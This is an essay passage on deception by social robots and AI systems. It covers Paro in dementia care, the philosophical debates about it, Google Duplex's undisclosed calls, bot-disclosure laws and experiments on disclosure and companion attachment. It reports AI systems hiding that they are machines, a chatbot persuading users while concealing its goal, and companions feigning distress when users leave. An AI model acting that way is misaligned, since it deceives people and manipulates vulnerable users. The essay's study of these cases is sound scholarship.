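Carers often give Paro, a robot seal, to people with dementia, who find it comforting. Unlike Replika's users, who knew that they were talking to software even when they grieved for it, some of these people may take Paro for a living animal, or forget that it is a machine soon after someone tells them. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about whether giving such people a robot pet deceives them.

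### How Paro responds to touch and voice

Paro is a Japanese robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and sounds like a real seal pup. It has touch and sound sensors, so it responds to stroking and speech. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review of devices for social care, it can learn to respond to a name, and a simple model of emotion makes it appear happy, angry or sleepy. It doesn't talk, so any false impression comes from how it looks and behaves.

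Care homes use Paro to calm and occupy residents. More than half of care home residents with dementia have symptoms such as agitation, and doctors often prescribe drugs first, despite the side effects. Visits from real animals can help, but the animals need looking after and some residents are afraid of them.

### The Australian trial

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested Paro on 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. Each home gave all its participants the same treatment. In nine homes, 138 residents received a working Paro. In ten others, 140 received a Paro with its robotic features switched off, which made it a soft toy. The remaining 137 received only their usual care.

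Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with the same introductory words, left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes, and came back to collect it. Earlier studies had used a person to encourage residents to play with Paro, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the person was helping. The researchers filmed residents before and during some sessions and measured how long they showed each kind of behaviour. Care staff also rated residents' agitation on a questionnaire.

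The numbers in the table are effect sizes, which express the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals vary. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome of the ten-week programme | Working Paro against switched-off Paro | Working Paro against usual care | Switched-off Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not comparable | Not comparable |
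| Talking to or about the seal | More (0.29) | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Showing pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Showing no emotion | No clear difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

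The staff ratings are the weakest part of the evidence, because many staff filled in the questionnaire only partly or not at all.

### What lifelike behaviour added

The two seals had the same fur and shape, and the visits were the same, so comparing them shows what Paro's movements and sounds contribute. The movements and sounds held residents' attention. In the tenth week, residents looked at the working seal about two and a half times as long as at the switched-off one.

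In the first week, the working Paro gave residents more pleasure than the toy (an effect size of 0.59). By the fifth week the difference was no longer clear, and by the tenth the working Paro's effect on pleasure had fallen to less than half its initial level. Moyle and colleagues call this a novelty effect and conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

That doesn't prove the toy is just as good. In the trial, plausible values for Paro's advantage over the toy in pleasure range from slightly below zero to 1.74 points. The difference between the seals could therefore be nothing, or it could be larger than Paro's measured advantage over usual care, which was 1.12 points. The comparison with usual care may also overstate the benefit of both seals, because nobody visited the usual-care residents to hand them something.

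Residents with a working Paro also showed more anger in the first and fifth weeks than those receiving usual care. The videos suggested that a few were angry about an interrupted activity, about other residents handling the seal, or about losing it when the session ended. The last reason matters ethically because it suggests some residents had become attached to the seal.

Reviews since the trial are broadly favourable, though they mix studies of varying quality. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* counts seven studies in which Paro significantly improved some aspect of well-being, including three on quality of life. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a 2023 review of technology for dementia care, describes an analysis in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained the most. This is only a hint that Paro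 does not work mainly by fooling people. If it did, one might expect the most confused residents to benefit most, but they may also have noticed the robot less.

The trial did not measure what residents thought they were holding, so it can't show whether their pleasure depended on a mistake, as critics of robot pets claim.

### The duty to see the world as it is

Fifteen years before he wrote about sex robots, Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to the idea of giving robot pets to lonely older people. His main example was AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". His argument can be set out in five steps:

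1. The company of an animal is valuable largely because the animal has experiences of its own, so its owner can share things with it and be loved by it.
2. A robot pet experiences nothing and only imitates an animal.
3. To get the most important benefits of a pet from it, the owner must therefore mistake it for an animal, consciously or unconsciously.
4. Such a mistake is a form of sentimentality, and it violates a weak duty that people owe themselves to see the world accurately.
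5. It is unethical to design and make robots that presuppose or encourage the mistake.

The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow concedes that stroking a soft, warm robot might relax people as stroking an animal does, and that a robot pet could give its owner something to talk about. Neither benefit requires a delusion. He could reply that these are the lesser benefits of owning a pet, but they may be the ones that matter most to a frightened care home resident. In the trial, the soft toy did about as well as the robot on several measures, which also suggests that simulated feeling isn't essential to the comfort.

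The fourth step does not fit dementia well, because a person can hardly have a duty to see accurately what her illness prevents her from seeing. Sparrow's argument then has to rest on the duties of whoever made the robot or gave it to her.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, extend the charge to all robots in aged care. They call the use of robots as companions "akin to deception" because its supposed benefits depend on people believing that robots are something they are not. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, reduce the Sparrows' case to three claims: people want someone to care about them, a robot can't, and people have a duty to perceive the world accurately. By this argument, a robot that makes someone feel cared for has deluded them.

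Sparrow and Sparrow also expect care home managers to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend, because the homes are short of money. This practical worry would remain even if nobody were deceived. For some residents, the person who cleans the room provides much of the day's conversation. Moyle and colleagues likewise say that Paro should not replace staff time, and recommend using it when staff are busy.

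The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to robots displaying feelings at all. She accepts that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but says that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love" (quoted in Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*). In her view, a robot that laughs or shows concern tricks people into believing that the relationship is mutual.

### Whether anyone is deceived

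Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who wrote about Nina and her care robot, doubt that Paro deceives anybody. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) report in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that Sorell and Draper think deception requires someone to deliberately create the false belief that a robot is a real person or animal. Paro's makers want it to comfort people, which it can do without anyone thinking it is a real seal. Sorell and Draper add that deception in robotics is wrong only if it manipulates someone for the deceiver's own ends.

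This is a strict standard for deception. It would clear a company whose robot convinced thousands of people that it loved them, as long as they all knew it was a robot. It also depends on what the designers intended, which a resident's family can rarely find out.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares robots to a magic show. The designer, the machine and the user create the illusion together, and an audience can enjoy a trick while knowing that it is one. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, similarly disputes that people who are fond of robot pets must be sentimental. He draws on attempts to explain why readers have feelings about characters they know are invented.

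The comparisons with fiction and theatre describe many owners of robot pets well. A woman who talks to her robot cat may not believe that it understands her, just as a reader of *Anna Karenina* doesn't believe that Anna exists. But theatregoers know that they are watching a performance, and Sharkey and Sharkey point out that very young children and older people with cognitive impairments are less likely to know this.

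Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel go further and deny that responding to a robot's social cues requires any false belief. In Danaher's account of their argument, one party's display of emotion triggers a reaction before the other has worked out what anyone is feeling. Emotions help the two coordinate, and a cue is true or false depending on whether it helps them do so. On this view, if Paro coos and a resident keeps stroking it, the cue has worked, whatever she believes about the robot.

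They are probably right that a false belief isn't necessary, but some residents may well think that Paro is alive. A reaction that doesn't depend on belief may also be a problem. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, a 2020 paper, uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people know that something is a machine but still begin to care for it or hesitate to hurt it. The paper argues that people are not always willingly deceived in this way, because they are often unaware of the effect. If so, correcting their beliefs about the machine won't remove the effect.

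### Deception without intent

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception can happen without anyone intending it, and they focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of an inedible species, although the butterfly intends nothing. Their best human example is doll therapy, in which carers give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia. The manufacturers meant the dolls as children's toys, but some people come to believe the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed so it can sleep.

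Sharkey and Sharkey don't think such deceptions are always wrong. They judge them by the likely harm to individuals and society, and they accept that Paro can benefit people. They trace the harms to two mistakes. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, worry about the robot, or tell it things that its maker then passes on. People who think a robot understands the world may follow its bad advice or leave it in charge of someone who needs watching.

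Families can make these mistakes too. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a 2019 review, quotes a relative who called the seal "somebody to talk to" and said the resident was not lonely. That may be true, and would be good news. But the Sharkeys fear that relatives who think this way will visit less often, and a resident who had fewer visits because of the robot would be worse off even if she enjoyed the seal.

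The Sharkeys and Sorell and Draper disagree partly because they define deception differently. Sorell and Draper's definition is suited to deciding whether a designer behaved dishonestly, while the Sharkeys' is suited to deciding whether a care home should buy the robot. A designer who didn't mean to mislead users may still be to blame if their mistake was easy to foresee. The Sharkeys therefore want companies that make robots for vulnerable people to show that their products are safe and beneficial before selling them, as drug companies must.

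Their standard needs evidence that is hard to collect. They concede that many of the risks they describe are speculative, partly because experiments that might cause such harm would be unethical. The standard also allows a comforting delusion that harms nobody, which Sparrow would still condemn. Some people would share his objection if they were the ones deluded. A retired engineer might hate the thought of one day cuddling a machine that she took for a seal, even if she would be happy doing it.

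### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher thinks the debate has run together different things. In his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the usual expectations about such signals, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or of someone behind it. He then sorts deceptions by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give a patient a misleading picture of her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
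- Superficial state deception, such as the tower robot's sobbing, suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Turkle would put a robot's affection here.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone who is undressing while a camera elsewhere in its body goes on recording.

Danaher sees nothing special about the first kind, because the rules for human liars apply to it. He considers the third the worst because it can be a betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as that between a customer and a shopkeeper, from "thick" ones, such as friendship. Thick relations depend on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a companion robot can build such a relation by sharing someone's daily life. In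 his view, if it secretly works for a company or government against that person's interests, it does a wrong that an ordinary surveillance camera does not.

Danaher's explanation has the odd consequence that he must deny the robot's affection was fake, because on his account a robot can betray someone only if the relationship was already real. He admits this, and even says that people who think all relationships with robots are fake can't easily explain what is especially bad about the spying.

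But people can fake friendship. If an undercover police officer befriends a protester in order to inform on her, the officer wrongs her badly by using her trust to get at her secrets, and the pretence of friendship makes the wrong worse. A company that hides a camera in a cuddly robot exploits its user's trust in much the same way, whether or not the robot is capable of friendship. Danaher's conclusion about hidden state deception therefore doesn't depend on his view of affection.

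### Whether displayed affection can be genuine

That view, called ethical behaviourism, holds that for ethical purposes a robot's outward behaviour is the best evidence of what it feels, and that no inner fact overrides this evidence. If a robot consistently acts as if it loves someone, that person is entitled to believe that it does. Danaher argues that we judge other people this way, since nobody can look inside a partner's mind. He thinks that being made of flesh can't be decisive. He also thinks that having a normal brain can't be, because some people with much less brain tissue than usual behave like anyone else and we don't doubt their feelings.

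The theory requires behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete, so painted eyes don't show that a robot can see. A companion that professes love but acts against its user's interests may be, in Danaher's words, a "conniving companion". The chatbot that begged a woman not to leave might fail this test. Paro would pass only in part, because it coos when stroked but can't do most of what people do for those they love. Danaher would call its affection incomplete rather than false.

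Behaviour is good evidence of feeling only when feeling is the best explanation for it, as it usually is with a human partner. Engineers programmed Paro to produce signs of happiness, so anyone who knows this has another explanation for its cooing. The tower robot's scripted sobs are a clearer example. Danaher would reply that observing more of the robot's behaviour exposes such cases, but a resident who sees Paro for 15 minutes at a time can't do that.

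Danaher also says that we should err on the side of including too many beings among those we owe something to. That is a reason to treat a robot gently if it might feel pain, but a poor reason to believe that it cares about you. Being kind to an unfeeling machine does little harm, whereas someone who wrongly believes that a machine cares about him may give up friends for it or take its advice. Berzuk and colleagues make the related criticism that false impressions of a robot's abilities can lead people to trust it too much.

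Danaher is right that a robot's affectionate signals are not automatically deceptive. When everyone knows a toy cat is a toy, its purr misleads nobody. But his argument does not show that the affection is real. If a robot's makers know of no feeling behind the display, and the user relies on there being one, "deception" still seems the right word.

### How people judge the three kinds

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to read one of three stories, each matching one of Danaher's kinds of deception. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100.

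| Kind of deception | What the robot does | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Said it was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Superficial state | Tells a co-worker that carrying a couch will leave it sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Hidden state | Films a guest in a holiday rental while cleaning | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

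These results support Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst kind. They do not support his view of superficial state deception, which most participants considered deceptive and generally disapproved of. However, participants read in the story that the robot has no feelings, while Danaher argues that people aren't in a position to know this. They were also judging a complaint about sore muscles that got a human colleague to take over the robot's work, and they might have judged a cooing seal less harshly.

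The stories also differ in other ways. People would object to a hidden camera in a smoke alarm, so some of their anger at the cleaning robot was surely about privacy. Of the 161 people who read that story, 111 blamed the property's owner or manager for the filming. The robot in Maria's story had a kind motive, and 58% of readers justified its lie on the grounds that it spared her feelings or prevented harm. Only about a quarter offered one of the usual excuses for either of the other robots. With only one story for each kind of deception, we can't tell how much of the difference in reactions comes from the kind of deception and how much from the plot.

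### A principle of transparency

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, has a set of principles for robotics. The fourth, as Sharkey and Sharkey quote it, is that designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that "their machine nature should be made transparent".

Prescott's *Robots are not just tools* asks what counts as deceptive design. If Sparrow and Sparrow are right that every companion robot deceives, the principle against deceptive design would make all of them unethical. Prescott also doubts that people will see a robot as a tool once its nature is transparent. Some chatbot users still sensed a will in companions they had set up themselves, which supports this doubt.

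The first half of the principle forbids deceptive design that exploits people, and Paro doesn't obviously do that. It sells nothing to the resident and requires only her attention. The second half requires transparency whether or not anyone is exploited, but doesn't specify to whom. The staff and relatives who choose Paro know it is a machine, but its fur and movements help to hide this from the person holding it.

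### Disclosure to someone who will forget it

If a carer tells a resident with advanced dementia that Paro is a robot, the resident may forget by the afternoon. Matthias Scheutz once suggested that the law should require robots to remind people continuously that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that these reminders would prevent attachment, and fear that they would spoil the comfort for people who need it.

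Repeating the truth to Maria could be cruel because she might hear of her husband's death as if for the first time. Learning that a seal is a machine is seldom as bad, and some residents would shrug or perhaps find it funny. Even so, repeating it all day does little good if a resident can't retain it, and it makes those who become upset each time suffer for the sake of a principle. A resident who asks, though, deserves a true answer, because a carer who lied would be deliberately causing a mistake that nobody had encouraged before.

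A robot's appearance can show users that it is a machine every time they look at it, so they don't have to remember being told. Sparrow observes that AIBO's plastic body and mechanical walk created little illusion that it was alive. The drawback is that softness may be a large part of what people like about Paro, and the Australian trial didn't include a hard plastic seal for comparison.

Staff can also watch for signs that mistaking Paro for an animal has begun to harm a resident. It probably doesn't matter if she calls it "he", but staff should step in if she saves her lunch for it or lies awake worrying about it. The best time to ask someone whether she would mind being comforted by a robot she took for an animal is early in her illness, when she can still understand the question. Asking then would give the retired engineer a chance to refuse.

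### Consent to social cues

Berzuk and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers in Canada, doubt that people who are told the truth about a robot can then decide freely how to respond, so telling them may not be enough. In law and medicine, informed consent requires a person to understand what she is agreeing to as well as receive the information. Berzuk and colleagues argue that social robots undermine this consent because a robot's appearance doesn't match its abilities, so users form a false picture of it. They add that its social cues trigger reactions rooted in biology, which may persist even when users know the truth.

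They cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a tedious task. The participants knew they could stop at any time, yet nearly half obeyed when the robot pressed them, and many thought it was broken or mistaken. This shows that a robot can exert social pressure on people who know it is a robot. Their consent may still have been valid, since a human supervisor might have had the same effect, and people can generally still consent to work for one.

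People can also consent to reactions they can't control. They choose to see sad films knowing that they will cry. To consent, they need a fair idea of what will happen, the freedom to leave, and some assurance that nobody will use the reaction against them. Berzuk and colleagues accept that most forms of influence may be harmless, and suggest that designers concentrate on those that interfere with the decision to use the robot at all.

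They also draw a useful comparison with bars. The law imposes a duty of care on a bar because it profits from the drinking that impairs its customers' judgment. A company that profits from users' attachment to a robot could owe them a similar duty, no matter how clearly it told them that the robot was a machine.

For residents who could not give informed consent, Moyle and colleagues obtained it from the next of kin. They also asked every resident for verbal assent at each session. A resident can give or refuse assent without understanding robots, because she only has to know whether she wants this furry thing on her lap, and she can change her mind by pushing it away. But her assent covers only what she can see and feel. If a seal like Paro recorded her conversations for its maker, enjoying its company would not mean she had agreed to that.

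## Google Duplex and the experiments on telling people they face a machine

A care home resident with dementia may mistake Paro for a real seal. Healthy people can make a similar mistake on the telephone, where they have only a voice to go by. In May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a program that phoned businesses in a human-sounding voice without mentioning that it was a machine. The outcry drew attention to the question of how people behave once they know they are dealing with a machine, which researchers had studied since at least the 1990s.

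### The Duplex calls

Duplex makes phone calls to book haircuts and restaurant tables for people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played recordings of two calls at a software developers' conference. According to Quartz, quoted in Slashdot's *Should Calls From Google's 'Duplex' System Include Initial Warning Announcements?*, neither of the people who answered seemed to realise that the caller was a computer. Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reports that some critics suspected Google had staged the calls, partly because the employees didn't give the name of their business when they picked up.

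Google had worked hard to make the voice convincing. In *Google Duplex*, the engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain that the program said "hmm" and "uh" while it was still processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts. It answered a simple "hello?" almost at once, but sometimes waited longer than it needed to before replying to a complicated sentence. The engineers also called transparency a key part of the service, by which they meant that a business should understand the purpose of the call. They didn't promise that Duplex would identify itself as a machine.

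Critics were not satisfied. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, wrote that the company was late to recognise the problem. Within days, a spokeswoman promised a product "with disclosure built-in", according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Confirms Controversial Duplex AI Will Identify Itself to Humans* (2018). But Google declined to comment when BuzzFeed News asked, for *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, whether Duplex would reveal that an AI was calling or only that it might be recording.

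By late June, Google had decided that Duplex would disclose both that it was automated and that it was recording. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a sample call in which Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service" and said it would record the call. When a reporter playing a restaurant employee objected to the recording, a human operator phoned back and finished the booking.

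The new version, which described itself as automated, still said "um". Google's Scott Huffman told reporters that people had hung up on an early, stilted prototype, and that bookings succeeded more often each time its speech became more natural. So the hesitations had a use besides deception, and they can hardly fool anyone who has just been told the caller is automated. A companion robot could also have a warm, natural voice and still be honest about being a machine.

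The deception in the original calls did little obvious harm, since the salon got a real customer. Lauren Weinstein, a technology commentator quoted by Slashdot, thought that people are content to talk to automated systems if they know they are doing so, but object to being fooled. The salon employee who was fooled hadn't chosen to talk to a machine, whereas someone who downloads a companion app usually has.

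### Walsh's red flag and California's bot law

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, had already proposed a rule for such cases in his 2016 essay *Turing's Red Flag*. He recalled a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag to warn other people on the road. As a modern equivalent, he suggested that designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and that the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

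The calls that Pichai played broke both parts of Walsh's rule. The version that Google showed in June followed the second part, but its voice still sounded human. Paro can't follow the second part because it doesn't talk, and its fur arguably breaks the first. The rule's main attractions are that it is simple and applies before anyone has been harmed. But it also covers harmless cases, and people now remember the law of 1865 mostly as an example of excessive caution.

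California passed a much narrower law in September 2018, which took effect the following July. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California under these conditions:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to deceive the other about the content of the communication.
- The aim of the deception is to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote.

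Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is safe from liability. The law was a response to fake accounts that sold things or spread political messages, and it left out much of what worried people about Duplex. It defines "online" as public websites and apps, so it doesn't cover an ordinary phone call. It also doesn't create a general duty to disclose. A companion chatbot could have claimed to be human without breaking this law, provided nobody was using the lie to sell something or win a vote. If the operator used the lie to sell subscriptions, a prosecutor might have had a case, but would still have had to prove the operator's intent.

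### A game with a hidden partner

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested how much worse a machine does when people are told it is a machine. They recruited 698 people online to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the usual textbook payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 3, as it was in the experiment.

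| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

In a single round, you do better by defecting, whatever your partner does. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1 point instead of the 3 you would get by both cooperating. Repeating the game makes cooperation more attractive, because each player can reward or punish the other later. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, and two who always defect earn 50 each.

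Each participant played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot rewarded cooperation, cautiously forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest:

| Actual partner | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

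People who played with a bot, whether or not they knew it, cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a human. But cooperation was about ten percentage points lower when people believed their partner was a bot, even if the partner was a human whom the researchers had labelled as one. This was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. Bots identified as bots at first drew less cooperation than human partners did, and they caught up late in the game only because cooperation between humans had declined.

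The label made no clear difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same choices so far. This suggests that participants responded less generously to the same behaviour when they thought it came from a bot, rather than rejecting bots outright. The bot also learned to expect less from people who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Part of the penalty may therefore have come from each side adjusting to the other.

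Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to remove the penalty without deception. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people seem to do better if they treat it like a human, but the advice made essentially no difference.

The trade-off is therefore between honesty about being a machine and cooperation that benefits both sides. The experiment shows this clearly, but only for an anonymous game in which the players never talked. It also ran in December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had used a capable chatbot.

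### Sales calls with and without disclosure

Xueming Luo, a marketing professor at Temple University, and three colleagues found a much larger penalty among real customers. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), they randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

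The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a machine. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Luo told Temple University (2020) that sales can fall just as far when customers realize on their own that they are talking to a bot as when they are told. An undisclosed bot therefore keeps its advantage only as long as customers believe it is human.

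The company had to trade off honesty against sales, but it is less clear what the customers lost. Disclosure harmed them if it led them to turn down a product that would have helped them, but protected them from the sales pitch if they didn't need the product. The fall in purchases doesn't show which happened, so it is a poor measure of whether disclosure was good for customers.

Customers' previous experience with AI softened the effect, and so did disclosing later. The first finding suggests that the penalty might shrink as AI becomes familiar. Late disclosure is a more questionable remedy, because it works partly by letting customers form an impression of the caller while they still think it is human.

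### Correcting a false belief

These experiments show that telling people they are dealing with a machine changes their behaviour when they would otherwise believe it was human. Disclosure can also lead people to underestimate the machine's ability. In the game, people who knew their partner was a bot treated it as a worse partner than it was, and earned less as a result. Luo and his colleagues likewise attribute the drop in sales to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent.

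Most people who talk to a chatbot now already know it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in this situation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. They rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the disclosure differed.

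| Group | People | What they saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | A card before the chat and a banner during it, identifying an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | 497 | The same card with the chatbot's goal and instructions added, and a banner stating that it was there to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

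The label alone had practically no effect. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points, and the data ruled out a reduction or increase of more than about two points. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so people had not overlooked it. But it gave them no new information, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% even believed they had seen a label.

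Disclosing intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, with a plausible range from 4.4 to 9.2. The reduction was a quarter of a standard deviation, small by the usual convention but about half of the chatbot's influence. People shown the disclosure argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. About a fifth of them didn't remember the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

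The result is more striking because everyone in the study had read that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, so they could have guessed that it wanted to persuade them. Being told directly, with the actual instructions on the screen, still made a difference. The card revealed the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal together, so it isn't clear which of them caused the effect. The effect might also wear off as people get used to such notices, and it depends on the operator reporting its instructions truthfully.

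In 2018, Google first offered to make the purpose of Duplex calls clear, and only later agreed to disclose that the caller was a machine. For a restaurant booking, this got the priorities wrong, because it was obvious why Duplex was calling but not that it was a machine. Users of companion chatbots, by contrast, often know they are talking to software but may not know that it has been instructed to keep them chatting or to sell them a more expensive plan.

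Disclosing intent may not halve a companion's influence. In the label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning people that a chatbot tended to agree with them did not reliably change how right they felt they were in their own quarrels. The two studies measured different things, but the warnings may also have done less because this chatbot was telling people what they wanted to hear about their own lives, which is closer to how a companion usually influences people. The chatbot in the British study was pushing participants towards someone else's view on policies that mattered only moderately to them (they rated the policies' importance at about 43 out of 100).

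Telling people they are talking to a machine can still correct a mistake when they believe it is human, as they may on the phone or after a chatbot has told them so. Correcting that mistake is a good reason for disclosure in those cases, but a weak one for most people who knowingly use a companion.

### Weakening an attachment

Some lawmakers hope that disclosure will also stop people from becoming too attached to a companion. New York, for instance, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, the two researchers who oppose reminders on a schedule, think this may fail or even backfire. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, and UW-Milwaukee set out their reasons, which can be put as four claims:

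1. People who feel close to a chatbot generally know that it isn't human, so a reminder is unlikely to prevent attachment.
2. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding strengthens attachment, so reminders could increase it.
3. Some users are comforted by their companion and saddened by the knowledge that it is artificial. Reminders could make that sadness worse, especially for someone with nobody else to turn to.
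4. In the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join it.

The first claim has the best support, since several studies have found that people become attached even when they know they are talking to a machine. But knowing this is different from being reminded of it during an intimate conversation. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but a warning may still affect whether they light the next cigarette.

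The second claim combines two findings that are plausible separately, but nobody has shown that reminders make companion users confide more. It is also hard to reconcile with the first claim. If reminders tell users nothing because they already know the chatbot isn't human, it is hard to see why reminders would make them noticeably more willing to confide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that a reminder brings the fact to mind, but then it might also weaken attachment.

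The evidence for the third claim is about the sadness and doesn't show how reminders affect it. The fourth claim draws on the final message of a young person who died by suicide, expressing a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The message is a reason for great care, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted the wish. The argument that reminders cause harm is therefore almost entirely an inference from related research. Campos-Castillo acknowledges this gap and calls for more research.

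The experiments that followed in 2026 have not filled this gap. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied political persuasion, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal disputes, but neither recruited people because they had a companion. A direct test would randomly assign companion users to different reminders, or to none, and follow their attachment, loneliness and distress for several weeks. It would be difficult to run safely because a badly timed reminder might hurt the users who most need studying. But companies already send reminders to such people without publicly measuring the results, and researchers running a careful trial would at least watch for harm.

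Other research gives reason to doubt that knowing a companion is a machine has much effect on users' attachment to it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, who use the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't truly care while still feeling connected to it. It also describes a study of people who used Soulmate, a companion that its developer shut down. Most of them described the shutdown as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service.

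The machine's behavior seems to matter more than disclosure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, and attachment was highest when it did so moderately. The weekly questionnaire asked participants whether they felt connected to "the AI" and sad when their conversations with it were over, so they could hardly have forgotten that it was a machine.

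*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers using companion chatbots. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. A third wrote about a companion as if it had died after an update changed its personality.

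Namvarpour and colleagues did not verify anyone's age. They used a language model to infer it from clues such as mentions of exams or parents, and its results matched the reference labels on about 91% of the 1,000 posts used to check it. They also instructed the model that picked out quotations to look for dependence and distress. The study therefore can't establish how common such guilt or grief is among teenagers, but it can show that both occur in people who know their companion is artificial. One clear example is enough to refute the idea that this knowledge always prevents them.

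The teenager felt guilty because the chatbot behaved as if it were hurt. A notice every few hours that the chatbot is a machine would not stop that behaviour. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions stop expressing jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. This would be a better remedy than a reminder because it would remove the superficial state deception instead of only contradicting it.

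If operators do send reminders, their timing probably matters. UW-Milwaukee reports that the two researchers expect reminders to do more harm when a lonely user has come for support than during a less emotional conversation. A timer can't adjust for this, but a current language model could often recognise a user's distress and postpone the reminder, although it would sometimes misjudge him. It should not postpone answering a direct question. If the lonely man with the medicine asks whether he is talking to a real person, he has raised the subject himself, and the companion can answer truthfully and gently, then talk about it with him.

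### Respecting a right to know

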